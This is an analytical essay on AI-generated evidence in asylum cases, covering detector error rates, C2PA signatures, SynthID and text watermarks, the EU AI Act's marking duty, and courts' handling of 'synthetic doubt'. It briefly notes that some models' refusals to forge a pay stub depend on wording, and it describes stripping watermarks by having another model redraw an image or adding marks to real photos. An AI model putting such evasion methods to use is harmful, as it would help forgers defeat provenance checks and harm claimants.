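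When several models agree that a picture is real, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Tan and colleagues calculated that four independent models with the measured hit rates would all miss the same fake about 9.9% of the time. In their test, 38.8% of the fakes got past all four models, because the models tended to fail on the same images.

### A thousand documents

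Even a good detector wrongly flags many genuine documents if most of the documents it examines are genuine. Suppose claimants file 1,000 documents, 100 of them synthetic, and a detector flags 90% of the synthetic documents and 5% of the genuine ones. It flags 90 synthetic documents and 45 genuine ones, so a third of the flagged documents are genuine.

The proportion of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common fakes are. If only 20 of the 1,000 documents were synthetic, the same detector would flag 18 of them along with 49 genuine ones, and nearly three quarters of its flags would be wrong. The Dutch border police found that about 2 percent of passports and identity cards at Ter Apel were false, but nobody knows the figure for warrants or letters.

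How far a flag can be trusted depends partly on the detector's error rates. If 100 of 1,000 documents were synthetic, students as accurate as those in SynCred-Bench would correctly flag about 60 and wrongly flag about 322, so 84% of their flags would be wrong. Hive AI would correctly flag about 75 and wrongly flag about 8, so about 10% would be wrong. That accuracy would justify a closer look at a flagged document, if Hive AI did as well on photographed papers from Kabul or Asmara as on English and Chinese images from the web.

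Claimants usually file several documents, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine documents and its errors are independent, an honest claimant who files ten has a 40% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). The errors may well be correlated, though, because the claimant may have photographed all ten documents with the same old phone. Fewer honest claimants would then get a flag, but some would get several at once, which a decision-maker could easily mistake for strong proof of fraud.

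### When everyone can produce a warrant

In the earlier example, 40 of every 100 true claimants but only 10 of every 100 false ones could produce a warrant, a likelihood ratio of 4. Generative AI hardly changes the first number, since a woman whose warrant is in a police station in Asmara still can't get it, but it raises the second. If the second number reaches 40, the ratio falls to 1 and a warrant no longer helps the decision-maker tell true claims from false ones.

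If 90 of every 100 claimants with false stories can produce a warrant, compared with 40 of every 100 with true stories, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.44, so a warrant counts against the claimant. A decision-maker who starts out thinking a claimant 50% likely to be truthful should lower that to 31% if the claimant has a warrant and raise it to 86% if not.

That reversal probably wouldn't last. Once officials treated warrants as suspicious, false claimants and their advisers would stop filing them, and the ratio would move back towards 1. So the realistic worst case is that warrants become worthless as evidence, and officials would be wrong to hold them against the people who file them.

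Nobody knows how far the 10 has already risen. *How Firm Are AI Models' Ethical Boundaries? (2026)* tested 15 AI models and found that several leading ones made no edits when asked to alter a pay stub, although another's refusals depended on the wording of the request. Such refusals will stop some casual users but not a professional seller with other tools. The alleged sellers in London were still charging up to £4,500 in 2026, which weakly suggests that their customers wanted something a chatbot could not give them, such as people who would vouch for them.

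A detector could recover some of the warrants' lost value. Suppose that 40 of every 100 false claimants now have a warrant. Ten of them bought a printed one, as before, and 30 generated theirs. A detector that catches 90% of synthetic warrants and wrongly flags 5% of the others would pass 38 of the 40 true claimants' warrants, about 9.5 of the bought ones and 3 of the generated ones. The ratio for a warrant that passes is therefore 38 to 12.5, or about 3, compared with 1 without a detector and 4 before generative AI. With the students' error rates, the ratio would be only 1.4, and 14 of the 40 true claimants would have their warrants rejected.

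### Why a matching set counts once

The loss is far greater when a decision-maker relies on several items that support each other. Suppose a letter, a photograph and a news page are each as strong as the original warrant, with a ratio of 4. If the three are independent, about 6 in 100 true claimants and 1 in 1,000 false ones would have all three. Together their ratio is 64, which would raise a 50% chance that a claim is true to more than 98%.

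Now suppose that the 10 false claimants with a letter use an AI model to make all three items at once. All 10 now have the full set, compared with about 6 of the true claimants, so the ratio for the full set is 0.64. Each item on its own still has a ratio of 4, because 40 true claimants and 10 false ones have it. A judge who multiplies the three separate ratios will get 64, which is 100 times too high.

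Items that one person could have made from one account therefore count as one source, however many pages they fill. Matching names, dates and places show that the items have a common origin, but that origin may be the real event or the claimant's own witness statement. Ren and colleagues make the same point about bank documents. Checking whether account numbers match can expose a careless forger but cannot prove that the bank issued the documents.

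A second piece of evidence adds weight if the person who made it could not have controlled the first. For example, PJ's two Colombo lawyers separately fetched the same court file. A stranger's photograph of the same demonstration would also add weight, as would a newspaper that printed the story before the claimant left home.

### What changes for each kind of evidence

AI makes some kinds of evidence much easier to fake than others. The last column of the table lists what a forger would still have to find elsewhere.

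| Kind of evidence | What a false claimant needed before | What AI now supplies | What AI does not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original official papers | A corrupt clerk or a skilled forger | Correct wording and layout | Security paper, a stamp, an entry in the issuer's records |
| Scans of official papers | The same, or skill with editing software | Nearly everything visible | An entry in the issuer's records |
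| Private letters | A writer who knew the language and the story | The language, the style and the fit with the testimony | A writer who can answer questions |
| Photographs | A trip, some helpers or editing skill | The scene and the people in it | Other people's pictures of the same event |
| Voice messages and video | An actor | The voice or face | A person who can hold a conversation about shared events |
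| Medical reports | A doctor willing to lie | A plausible hospital note | Scars, and a clinician who examined them |
| Live witnesses | A person willing to lie | A script | The person |
| Country information | A publisher willing to print a false story | Articles in any number and many languages | Independent reporters, and archives older than the claim |

Physical papers have lost the least value as evidence. Vinogradov (2026, *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*) examined AI-made identity documents as a forensic expert would and found that they copied the look of real ones but not the materials, printing or security features. He also concluded that websites selling images of fake identity cards seem to rely mainly on templates taken from real documents, with AI playing a minor role. His study gives no error rates and predates GPT Image 2, which handles text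 better. But a better image still lacks the physical properties of a hologram, which an examiner can check by tilting the card.

Scans lack that protection, and AI also removes the language barrier that made them harder to fake. A seller in London who couldn't write a Pakistani police report in convincing Urdu can now generate one with AI in a minute and adapt it to each client's interview.

Private letters have probably lost the most value as evidence, because AI can now supply the style and local knowledge that used to be hard to imitate. A decision-maker can still test the writer's knowledge by asking about things the letter leaves out, such as who else was in the house that night. A model working from the claimant's statement does not have that information.

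AI lets people fake photographs without the travel or repeated settings that could give staged pictures away. But it cannot add the claimant to photographs a stranger took of the same march. Original files and account histories still help in checking whether a picture is real, and cameras that digitally sign their pictures may help more.

A recorded voice message now proves little about who spoke. Vinogradov recounts a 2019 fraud in which criminals used software to imitate a chief executive's voice and obtained a $243,000 transfer. Officials who check a letter by telephone should consider that the voice may be imitated, especially if the claimant supplied the number. Video can also be faked. Tan and colleagues mention a California case, unrelated to asylum, in which the court rejected AI-generated footage of a supposed witness and penalised those who filed it.

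Live witnesses keep most of their value, although they could always lie. A chatbot can write a better script than an adviser and rehearse the witness in their own language, but it cannot prepare them for every question. Live testimony is most valuable when the witness is in the room. In a video hearing, someone the court trusts may need to check who is at the other end.

A photographed discharge note from a hospital in the claimant's country is now as easy to fake as a private letter, and phoning the hospital to check it may be dangerous. A medical report by a doctor in the country of refuge is harder to fake, because the doctor has seen the scars and the court can ask for the notes. AI may still help a claimant rehearse symptoms, which matters more for psychological reports than for reports on burns.

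Country information affects every claimant from a country, so corrupting it would have the widest effect. The forged news pages in SynCred-Bench are pictures, which anyone can check by looking for the page on the publisher's website. Whole articles planted on real websites are harder to catch, because that search will find them. A seller might plant reports of a local persecution that several clients then describe. A persecuting government has a stronger motive and more money, and could fill the web with reassuring stories about the treatment of converts or returned exiles.

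Planted AI-written articles could end up in country reports. This risk is inferred from what the models can do, and no refugee decision seems to have exposed a case of it. Officials and experts who compile the reports can protect themselves by asking who first reported a story and whether that reporter had any contact with the place. Ten websites that repeat one planted article are a single source, as are a letter, a photograph and a news page made by one model.

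## Signed photographs and watermarks

Detection software looks for traces that image generators leave unintentionally. Several camera makers and AI companies instead have their products add information to a file when it is created. The C2PA standard gives a file a signed record of its origin, and Google's SynthID puts an invisible watermark into the output of an AI model. A valid C2PA record can show that a certain company's camera took a picture, and a SynthID watermark can show that an AI tool made or edited one. Neither can show that police beat the claimant, and most honest claimants will file photographs that have neither.

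### What a camera signs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft. It calls its records Content Credentials. The specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, sets out the parts of a record, and an older version from C2PA gives the example of a photograph. When somebody presses the shutter, a phone or camera that supports the standard does four things:

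1. It writes statements ("assertions") about the picture, such as details of the camera and a small preview image.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes even one pixel.
3. It lists the statements and the hash in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret digital key.
4. It embeds everything in the image file as a "manifest".

Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to make new signatures. According to *Identity Assertion* (2024), a companion specification, the signature comes from the company that made the hardware or software. If a cousin in Kabul takes the photograph, the record shows which company's hardware or software she used, but it need not include her name. She can add separate proof of her identity.

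An editing program that supports the standard adds its own manifest, with a new hash and its maker's signature, and keeps the camera's manifest as history. If only the record changes, for instance when somebody removes a statement from it, the program writes an "update manifest", according to C2PA's guidance. A program can also add a trusted time stamp, which C2PA describes as "proof of existence" at that moment.

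Checking software recalculates the hash, tests the signature, and looks up whether the signer is a company it trusts. There are three main results:

- *Valid record.* The file has not changed since the phone signed it. This is like the Dutch office's verdict of "genuine", which covers the object and not the event.
- *Mismatch.* Somebody changed the file after signing. The software cannot tell whether they swapped a face or merely saved a smaller copy.
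- *No record.* The software learns nothing about the picture.

Google's Pixel 10, on sale since 2025, signs every photograph that its camera app takes. Samsung's Galaxy S25, from the same year, adds a record only to pictures that its AI tools have made or edited. Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon have sold cameras that can sign, though Sony and Canon aimed the feature mainly at news organisations. Few people fleeing Eritrea or Afghanistan own any of these devices.

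Signing devices can also have faults. In 2025 a photographer found that the multiple-exposure mode of Nikon's Z6III could make the camera sign an existing image as if it were a new photograph. Nikon suspended its signing service.

### How SynthID marks a picture

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, marks the pictures that Google's models generate. One program, the encoder, changes the pixels of a finished picture too slightly for people to notice. Another, the decoder, scores how likely any given picture is to contain the mark.

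Engineers train the two programs together. They mark many pictures, then crop, compress, recolour and otherwise alter them, and adjust both programs until the decoder can still tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. They then choose the minimum score that counts as a detection, for example one that only 1 in 1,000 unmarked pictures reaches. The system can also give no verdict when a score falls between clearly marked and clearly unmarked. The mark can include a short message, which helps to distinguish the AI models and companies that use the system.

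OpenAI also uses SynthID. According to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), images from ChatGPT have had the SynthID watermark since May 2026, in addition to C2PA records, and supported audio has had it since July.

Gowal and colleagues tested the version of the watermark that Google offers to partners on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of alteration. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the decoder detected an average of 99.98% of the marked pictures, compared with 90.62% for the best rival system. It detected 99.72% when each alteration was at its most severe, and 98.06% under severe combinations of alterations.

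These are Google's own results on ordinary photographs. According to the same paper, drawings, logos and nearly uniform pictures are harder to mark invisibly, and a company can choose to leave some of them unmarked. A scanned warrant is mostly blank paper, so it may also be hard to mark. The results include no separate figure for a picture that somebody prints and photographs again.

Gowal and colleagues also concluded that perfect security against deliberate attacks was impossible. A forger can try to remove a watermark by having another AI model redraw the picture. Others can try to add a watermark to a real picture to make it look synthetic. This second attack should worry claimants more, and it may not require technical skill. A government that wants to discredit a real photograph of torture could ask a chatbot to brighten it slightly and then circulate the watermarked copy.

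### What survives copying

In *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026), two law students, one in Sweden and one in Azerbaijan, compared C2PA with three watermarks from academic research. They generated 12,000 images, recordings and videos and applied six kinds of alteration to them. They set each system to raise one false alarm per 1,000 items. They did not test SynthID.

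| System | Untouched | Recompressed, cropped or re-encoded as on social media | Redrawn by a different AI model | Deliberate attempt to remove the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA signature | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian Shading watermark | 99.3% | 86.2% | 67.1% | 24.3% |
| Tree-Ring watermark | 97.3% | 71.8% | 52.3% | 8.9% |
| Stable Signature watermark | 97.8% | 64.3% | 38.9% | 12.7% |

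A C2PA signature depends on an exact match between the file and its hash, so ordinary copying can break it. OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, resizing or screenshotting an image, or changing its file format, can remove the provenance record. Watermarks survive everyday handling much better, but a determined forger can remove many of them.

### How a watermark gets into text

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and often several choices would work equally well. Normally a random number decides among them. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermarking model uses a secret key and the preceding words to decide instead. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can count how often the words match the choices the key would have produced. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a version of Google's SynthID method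 for text. Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses its own system, textGrain.

Watermarks are easier to detect in long texts than in short ones because long texts contain more word choices. Fixed wording leaves few choices, so a forged summons full of dates, names and legal formulas would probably have a weaker watermark than a chatty letter from a sister. Each company has its own key, so Anthropic cannot tell from a watermark whether ChatGPT wrote a letter.

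Editing makes a text watermark harder to detect. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system detects about 80% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), with a target of one false alarm per 100 unwatermarked passages. If someone changes a quarter of the words, it detects 17%.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a version of ChatGPT that watermarks its text wrote a letter. At these rates, finding no watermark should lower that probability to about 17% if nobody has edited the letter, but only to about 46% if somebody may have changed a quarter of the words.

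OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to detection first. In August 2026 Anthropic said it would soon offer detection to others. That autumn, a judge still had no simple way to check whether AI had written a witness's letter.

### What "nothing found" means

Images are easier to check. Anyone can upload one to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it, according to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. OpenAI runs a public checker for images, audio files and PDFs made with its own tools, but it cannot yet check videos, according to the EBU, an association of public broadcasters.

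A positive result can be useful. In September 2026 the British fact-checker Full Fact found a SynthID mark in a widely shared clip, which linked the clip to Google's tools (*Video of 'asylum seeker' saying he wants 'more money and more freedom'*, 2026). Full Fact also showed that the content was false, because the man's words did not match reports of the real interview on which the clip seemed to be based.

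A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because the picture may be real, it may come from a tool that adds no mark, or copying may have destroyed the mark. For this reason, when OpenAI's checker finds no signal, it doesn't report whether OpenAI's tools made the image. The marks also do nothing about pictures from less scrupulous sources, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out.

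The easiest way to avoid watermarking is to use an open model, which people can download and run on their own computers. Google published its text watermarking method for other developers in 2024, and an image model can come with a watermarking step, but whoever runs the model can leave that step out.

Suppose half of the synthetic photographs in refugee files come from tools that add watermarks, and 90% of those watermarks survive. Of every 100 synthetic photographs, 45 will then show a watermark and 55 will not. Almost no real photographs will show one, so a missing watermark favours the photograph being real by a likelihood ratio of 100 to 55, or about 1.8. If forgers learn to avoid those tools and use them for only 10 of every 100 fakes, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and officials would have little reason to find a missing watermark reassuring.

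Checking also raises a privacy problem, because an official who uses these services has to send the claimant's photograph to a technology company. A tribunal that made these checks routine would have to decide who may upload a picture of an injured person and what the company may keep.

### One photograph of an injury

Suppose police in Asmara beat a man, and his sister photographs the welts on his back with a cheap phone. He escapes to Britain. She sends him the picture through a messaging app, and his lawyer prints it for the appeal. The table's last column shows what would happen to a fake from an AI tool that uses both systems.

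| Stage | C2PA check on the real picture | SynthID check on the real picture | The same checks on a marked fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sister takes the picture | No record, because her phone doesn't sign | No mark | Record and mark both found |
| The messaging app compresses it | Still no record. A record from an expensive phone would usually be lost here | No mark | Record lost, mark probably found |
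| The lawyer prints it | Nothing to check on paper | Nothing to check on paper | Nothing to check on paper |
| An official scans the print | No record from the phone | No mark | Record lost, mark possibly found |

A fake from a model without watermarks would produce all the same results as the real picture. The two systems can therefore expose a careless forger, but they cannot help this man prove that his photograph is real.

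To strengthen his evidence, his sister could send the picture as a file attachment, which many apps deliver unchanged. The lawyer could keep the file, record how and when it arrived, and have a trusted service time-stamp it. A time stamp from before the Home Office refused the claim would show that nobody made the picture to answer the refusal. It would not show whose back is in the picture, but a doctor in Britain could compare the welts with the man's scars, which would be better evidence than any signature.

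He should also keep the original if he improves the picture. If a friend uses an AI tool to sharpen a dark photograph, the new version may have a SynthID mark, and an official who checks only that version will learn that an AI tool processed it. By comparing it with the original, the official can see what the tool changed. The lawyer should also say who altered the picture and why, since the Chinese churchgoer lost his American case partly because he said nothing about his cropped photograph.

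### A false picture with a perfect signature

If someone had taken the staged photograph of two strangers in a bar with a Pixel 10, its C2PA record would be valid and the time correct, and the signature would make it look more trustworthy than the sister's photograph. But an honest letter may have a watermark under the new rules even if ChatGPT only translated it, as YR said of his.

| | What the item shows is true | What the item shows is false |
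|---|---|---|
| **Valid camera signature** | A photograph of a real injury | A staged photograph of a relationship |
| **AI watermark** | A faithful translation, or a sharpened picture of a real summons | An invented letter or scene |
| **Neither** | Most honest claimants' photographs | A fake from an unmarked model |

Anthropic states that every translation by a watermarking Claude model has a mark, because Claude chooses every word. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's word choices for the mark to be detectable. The mark does not show whether Claude wrote a letter or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who write a release themselves and have Claude clean it up. CEPA, a policy institute, says that a watermark "cannot show who did the thinking behind it".

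Translation is far more common in refugee cases than in press offices. Suppose claimants file 1,000 letters. AI invented 100 of them and people wrote the other 900, but AI tools translated 300 of the genuine ones. If all AI text has a detectable watermark, 400 letters will have one, and 300 of those will be genuine. A tribunal that treated a watermark as a sign of fraud would be wrong about three quarters of the marked letters, even if every watermark was correctly detected.

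A claimant can easily resolve the translation problem by filing the original letter with the translation and stating which tool produced the English text. The problem is harder to resolve when the sister has used AI to write in her own language because she is barely literate. The original will then also have a watermark, and the best test is to ask her about what the letter says.

### Article 50 and its code of practice

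Many of these marks result from European law. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems generate so that software can recognise them as artificial. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the EU market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Most companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

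The marks must be effective, robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible. The duty does not apply to tools that assist with standard editing or that do not substantially alter the material. That exception might apply when a friend sharpens a photograph of an injury, depending on the tool. But companies may mark such pictures anyway, so an official cannot tell from a mark whether the exception applied.

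The EU also has a code of practice that shows companies how to comply. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the first draft treated no single technique as sufficient and recommended combining several. This fits the test results above, since a signature contains more detail but a watermark survives copying. Anthropic signed the code in July and reports about 190 signatories. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company commits to marking the output of new models from launch.

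In May 2026 the European Commission (2026) also published a study of text marking, which described existing techniques as promising. One of its criteria was how difficult it is to learn and forge a mark. A claimant whose own words carried a forged mark would have no obvious way to prove the forgery.

Article 50 also requires people who use AI to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The duty does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which would exclude most claimants. It does cover professional sellers of false evidence, but claimants would not buy evidence labelled as AI-generated.

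The Act does not bind British or American companies that stay out of the EU market, but it can affect users outside the EU. Anthropic applies its text mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region, while OpenAI marks ChatGPT text only for users in the EU. A refugee in Munich who translates his sister's real letter with ChatGPT may therefore get a mark, while a forger in Lahore who uses it to invent a letter does not. Among letters written or translated with ChatGPT, marks could even be more common in honest claims than in false ones.

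### A formula for courts

The law students who ran the copying test want courts to use provenance systematically, through a "proof object" with three scores between 0 and 1. The scores are for a signed provenance record, a watermark and a "zero-knowledge attestation", a mathematical proof that an approved AI model produced the file, which does not reveal how the model works. The scores come with a description of what has happened to the file since its creation. A formula combines the scores into a likelihood ratio, and a court would admit the item if the ratio was at least 10.

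Translating technical error rates into likelihood ratios is a good idea. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva also propose a moderate instruction for juries, which allows them to weigh a record or watermark against everything else. They describe their thresholds as starting points. But the formula does not work for courts. With their weights for court proceedings it is:

score = 1 − (1 − 0.6 × record) × (1 − 0.3 × watermark) × (1 − 0.1 × attestation)

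likelihood ratio = score ÷ (1 − score)

A file with perfect results for camera signature, watermark and attestation scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.748, which gives a ratio of about 3. No file can therefore reach the required ratio of 10, although the paper's results show the system meeting it. A real photograph with a perfect camera signature has no watermark or attestation, so it scores 0.6 and gets a ratio of 1.5. The sister's unsigned photograph scores 0, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0, and a ratio of 0 means the picture is certainly not authentic.

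The formula also raises the score of a file that has an AI watermark. That makes sense for checking whether a company's model produced the file, but a refugee tribunal usually needs to know whether something other than an AI model produced it.

Different weights could correct the arithmetic, but a fixed threshold would still suit refugee cases badly. A court that required a ratio of 10 would throw out the earlier example of an imaginary arrest warrant, which had a ratio of 4, while British judges would weigh it with the rest of the evidence.

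The proposal addresses a real problem. The students cite the International Criminal Court's 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, which relied heavily on videos from social media. They argue that as convincing fakes become easier to make, courts should require more support for such videos, preferably a verifiable record of their origin. C2PA also lists raising the evidentiary value of important footage among the uses of its standard. Requiring such support may be reasonable when a prosecutor has investigators, but a refugee usually has to rely on whatever a relative happened to record.

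### People without the right phone

WITNESS, which helps people film human rights abuses, raised the main objections before C2PA existed. Its 2019 report *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* warned that people with old phones, modified software or poor internet connections might be unable to use authentication tools, and that others might then disbelieve them. It also warned that the location and device data that make a video easier to verify can lead the authorities to the person who filmed it. WITNESS later took part in the coalition's work on threats and harms. In 2023 its director, Sam Gregory, told a US Senate subcommittee that a record should show how a piece of media was made without revealing who made it.

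A missing signature should count for almost nothing at present. If 3 of every 100 truthful claimants and 1 of every 100 untruthful ones have a signed photograph, having one has a likelihood ratio of 3, and lacking one has a ratio of 97 to 99, or 0.98. If signing phones spread until the figures were 60 and 20, lacking one would have a ratio of one half. That ratio would be accurate on average but unfair to the claimants without a signed photograph, who would mostly be those with the cheapest phones and those whose relatives had sent photographs through a messaging app.

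The developers have answers to some concerns about access and privacy. C2PA intends its system to be optional and open to people regardless of the technology they have. Its standard lets an editor remove individual statements from a record. Google says each Pixel photograph gets its own signing certificate, so nobody can use the signatures to link two pictures to the same phone.

These measures protect only people who know about them. A woman who blurs a neighbour's face in a signed photograph may not realise that its provenance record could still contain a preview of the unblurred image. A system also stops being optional in practice if officials start to disbelieve people who opt out.

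### Apps for recording abuses

Some apps let ordinary phones take signed photographs. The International Bar Association launched one, eyeWitness to Atrocities, in 2015. The app records the time, the place and nearby phone signals with each photograph or video, and calculates a hash that would expose later changes. Users can anonymously send an encrypted copy to the organisation, which stores it and records who has handled it so that a court can trace the file back to the phone. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia leaders of crimes against humanity in a trial that used photographs from the app.

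ProofMode, a free, open-source app that the Guardian Project developed with WITNESS, works alongside the phone's normal camera and adds a signed file of hashes and sensor data. It gives users more control over whether to include their location and whom to send the data to. Tella, another free app, encrypts what it records and can be disguised as a calculator, which may help at a police checkpoint.

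These apps partly answer the objection about expensive phones, and their developers have taken the danger to sources seriously. But a small developer's signature may not get the same treatment as Google's. According to imgkey, an anonymous online guide to C2PA, checking software in 2026 usually shows signers outside the official trust list in a separate category. A judge who does not know why the category exists could easily read it as a warning.

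The harder problem is that somebody must install the app before the police arrive. Activists and professional monitors can plan for that, and their recordings may later support the country information that many claims depend on. A farmer whose sister photographs the injuries on his back the morning after a beating has probably never heard of the app, and an official could not reasonably expect him to have used it.

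## Distrusting all digital evidence

An official who receives an unsigned photograph from a relative's cheap phone often has no technical way to test it. One response is blanket discounting, which means giving little or no weight to all digital evidence because some of it could be synthetic. This saves time and requires neither a laboratory nor an accusation of forgery, but it harms claimants whose documents are real.

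### When a doubt deserves a closer look

War crimes judges face the same temptation to distrust all digital evidence. In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, Dashti (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Tehran, proposes rules for the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and it increasingly receives phone videos and social media posts as evidence. Dashti uses "synthetic doubt" to mean an objection that AI may have made or altered a piece of evidence.

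A commander who appears in a video giving an unlawful order can say that somebody cloned his voice. Even if the judges don't believe him, he may delay the trial or force the prosecution to pay for experts. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the more common people believe fabrication to be, the more credible such a denial is.

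Raising the objection takes one sentence, while answering it may take the original file, the platform's records and a laboratory. If judges demanded full forensic proof every time, they would lose much of the evidence from war zones. If they listened only to people who could already prove a forgery, a party without money or access to the original could never challenge a real fake. Dashti's scheme tries to avoid both results in three stages:

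1. The side that offers the item explains what it is, where it came from and how somebody preserved it. It discloses any provenance record, watermark or AI editing it knows about, but it doesn't have to create such records afterwards or run every file through a detector.
2. The side that objects gives a concrete reason to suspect this particular item, such as two versions that contradict each other, or a source that has spread manipulated material before. It doesn't have to prove that the item is fake. Pointing out that AI can fake videos is not enough.
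3. The judges choose a check that fits the seriousness of the doubt and the importance of the item. They can ask for a better copy, question a witness, order an expert report or look for corroboration. They can also give the item less weight, or exclude it in exceptional cases.

Dashti applies the scheme to the videos behind the 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud Al-Werfalli. Under it, his lawyers could have challenged the videos by pointing to a missing original or an unexplained edit, but not simply by arguing that people can fake execution videos. The lack of a signed provenance record would have carried no weight, given the age of the footage. Al-Werfalli died before appearing in court, and ICC judges have not yet ruled on a fully argued objection of this kind, so the scheme is untested.

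The accused in a criminal trial doesn't have to prove anything, but Dashti argues that they should have to give reasons for objecting to digital evidence. He points out that defendants at the ICC already have to announce an alibi in advance, which lets the prosecution prepare without making the defendant prove the alibi. If the defence can't be specific because the prosecution holds the original file, the judges should consider ordering the prosecution to disclose it before they call the objection too vague.

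### Why detector results are only clues

Dashti would let a detector's alarm prompt a closer look at an item, but not settle whether it is authentic. A detector's score depends on the file's quality, the cut-off that the software's makers chose and the material they trained it on, so it is not the probability that a video is fake. Evidence of international crimes is also often blurred, noisy and not in English.

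A judge who receives a score should therefore find out which file the software examined, which version of the tool produced the score, and how often that version is wrong on similar material. The judge should also ask whether running the tool again gives the same answer, because repeat runs often gave different answers in the portrait tests by Kim and colleagues.

Dashti also treats provenance data as a clue, because a careful log or a valid signature doesn't show that the recorded event was real. He usually treats a missing signature as neutral, which suits refugee evidence.

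### Moving the scheme to a refugee hearing

At the ICC, the prosecution usually offers the videos and an individual objects to them. In a refugee case, the individual offers the evidence and the state objects, so the closest parallel is Dashti's comments on defence evidence. He says that prosecutors who call it synthetic must give concrete reasons too, and that judges should consider what the party offering an item could realistically have preserved. Displaced witnesses, for example, can preserve less than an institution can.

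Borrowing this approach is compatible with the claimant's burden of proof. Claimants must show that their documents are reliable, but they can only answer doubts that somebody has stated, and the European Court of Human Rights already rejected a merely general allegation in M.A.'s case.

Other parts of the scheme need changes because it assumes that one side objects and independent judges decide whether the objection is good enough. But in the first decision on a refugee claim, the official who doubts the photograph also decides the case. The official would have to write down the specific doubt so that a judge could examine it on appeal.

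Dashti's list of concrete reasons is also too broad for refugee cases, because it includes missing originals, unexplained compression and a lack of corroboration for a central item. A genuine photograph that a frightened sister sent through a messaging app has all three features. If they were enough to justify suspicion, nearly every refugee photograph would be suspect, and requiring concrete reasons would protect few applicants. A better test is whether a feature appears more often in fakes than in genuine items from people in the same position. Under this test, a summons from a court that did not exist at the time would be suspect, but a file would not be suspect just because it was compressed.

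Dashti's scheme has a larger gap when an objection fails. The judges then order no extra checks, but the objector can still argue that the item deserves little weight. That is tolerable at the ICC, where the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In refugee hearings, judges rarely exclude evidence and the argument is nearly always about weight. An official could skip the closer review, give a photograph no weight and decide the case on the interview. So the requirement to give specific reasons would have to apply to any decision to give an item no weight.

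Looser rules of evidence can also help the person who files a doubtful item. *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* (Merminod, Dingle and Nickerson, 2026) describes *Breton*, a 2025 decision by Quebec's information access commission. The commission accepted that AI-generated evidence can mislead, but still admitted some AI-generated documents because source documents supported them and administrative bodies have flexible rules of evidence. A refugee decision-maker could treat a letter that a witness had ChatGPT translate in the same way.

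### What warnings about fakes do

A ministry worried about synthetic evidence will probably warn its officials about it. Experiments suggest that a warning alone makes people more suspicious but no better at spotting fakes.

The clearest results come from two online experiments that Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow ran with Americans in 2020 and reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). In one, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional treatment. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake version. For about half of each group, a short notice above the video warned that computers can make people appear to say things they never said.

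Participants rated their belief that the video was fake on a seven-point scale. The warning raised the average by 0.5 points among people who saw the deepfake and by 0.73 points among those who saw the real recording. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant, but an effective warning would have raised suspicion of the deepfake much more than of the real recording.

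In the other experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched a real 2002 clip in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the share who agreed that the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also made people 14.1 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported abortion access. The researchers chose the clip because its content was true but surprising, and much of what refugees report will also surprise an official who has never seen their country.

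A milder warning had a smaller effect. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation, another watched one about making art with the same tools, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then judged eight news items, four real and four AI-made.

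The odds of calling an item fake were 16% higher in the disinformation group than in the group without a video, which would raise a 50% chance to about 54%. The increase applied to real news as well as false news, and people became no better at telling them apart. The art video had no significant effect. A separate measure of each person's bias towards answering "fake" did not differ significantly between the groups, which weakens the evidence.

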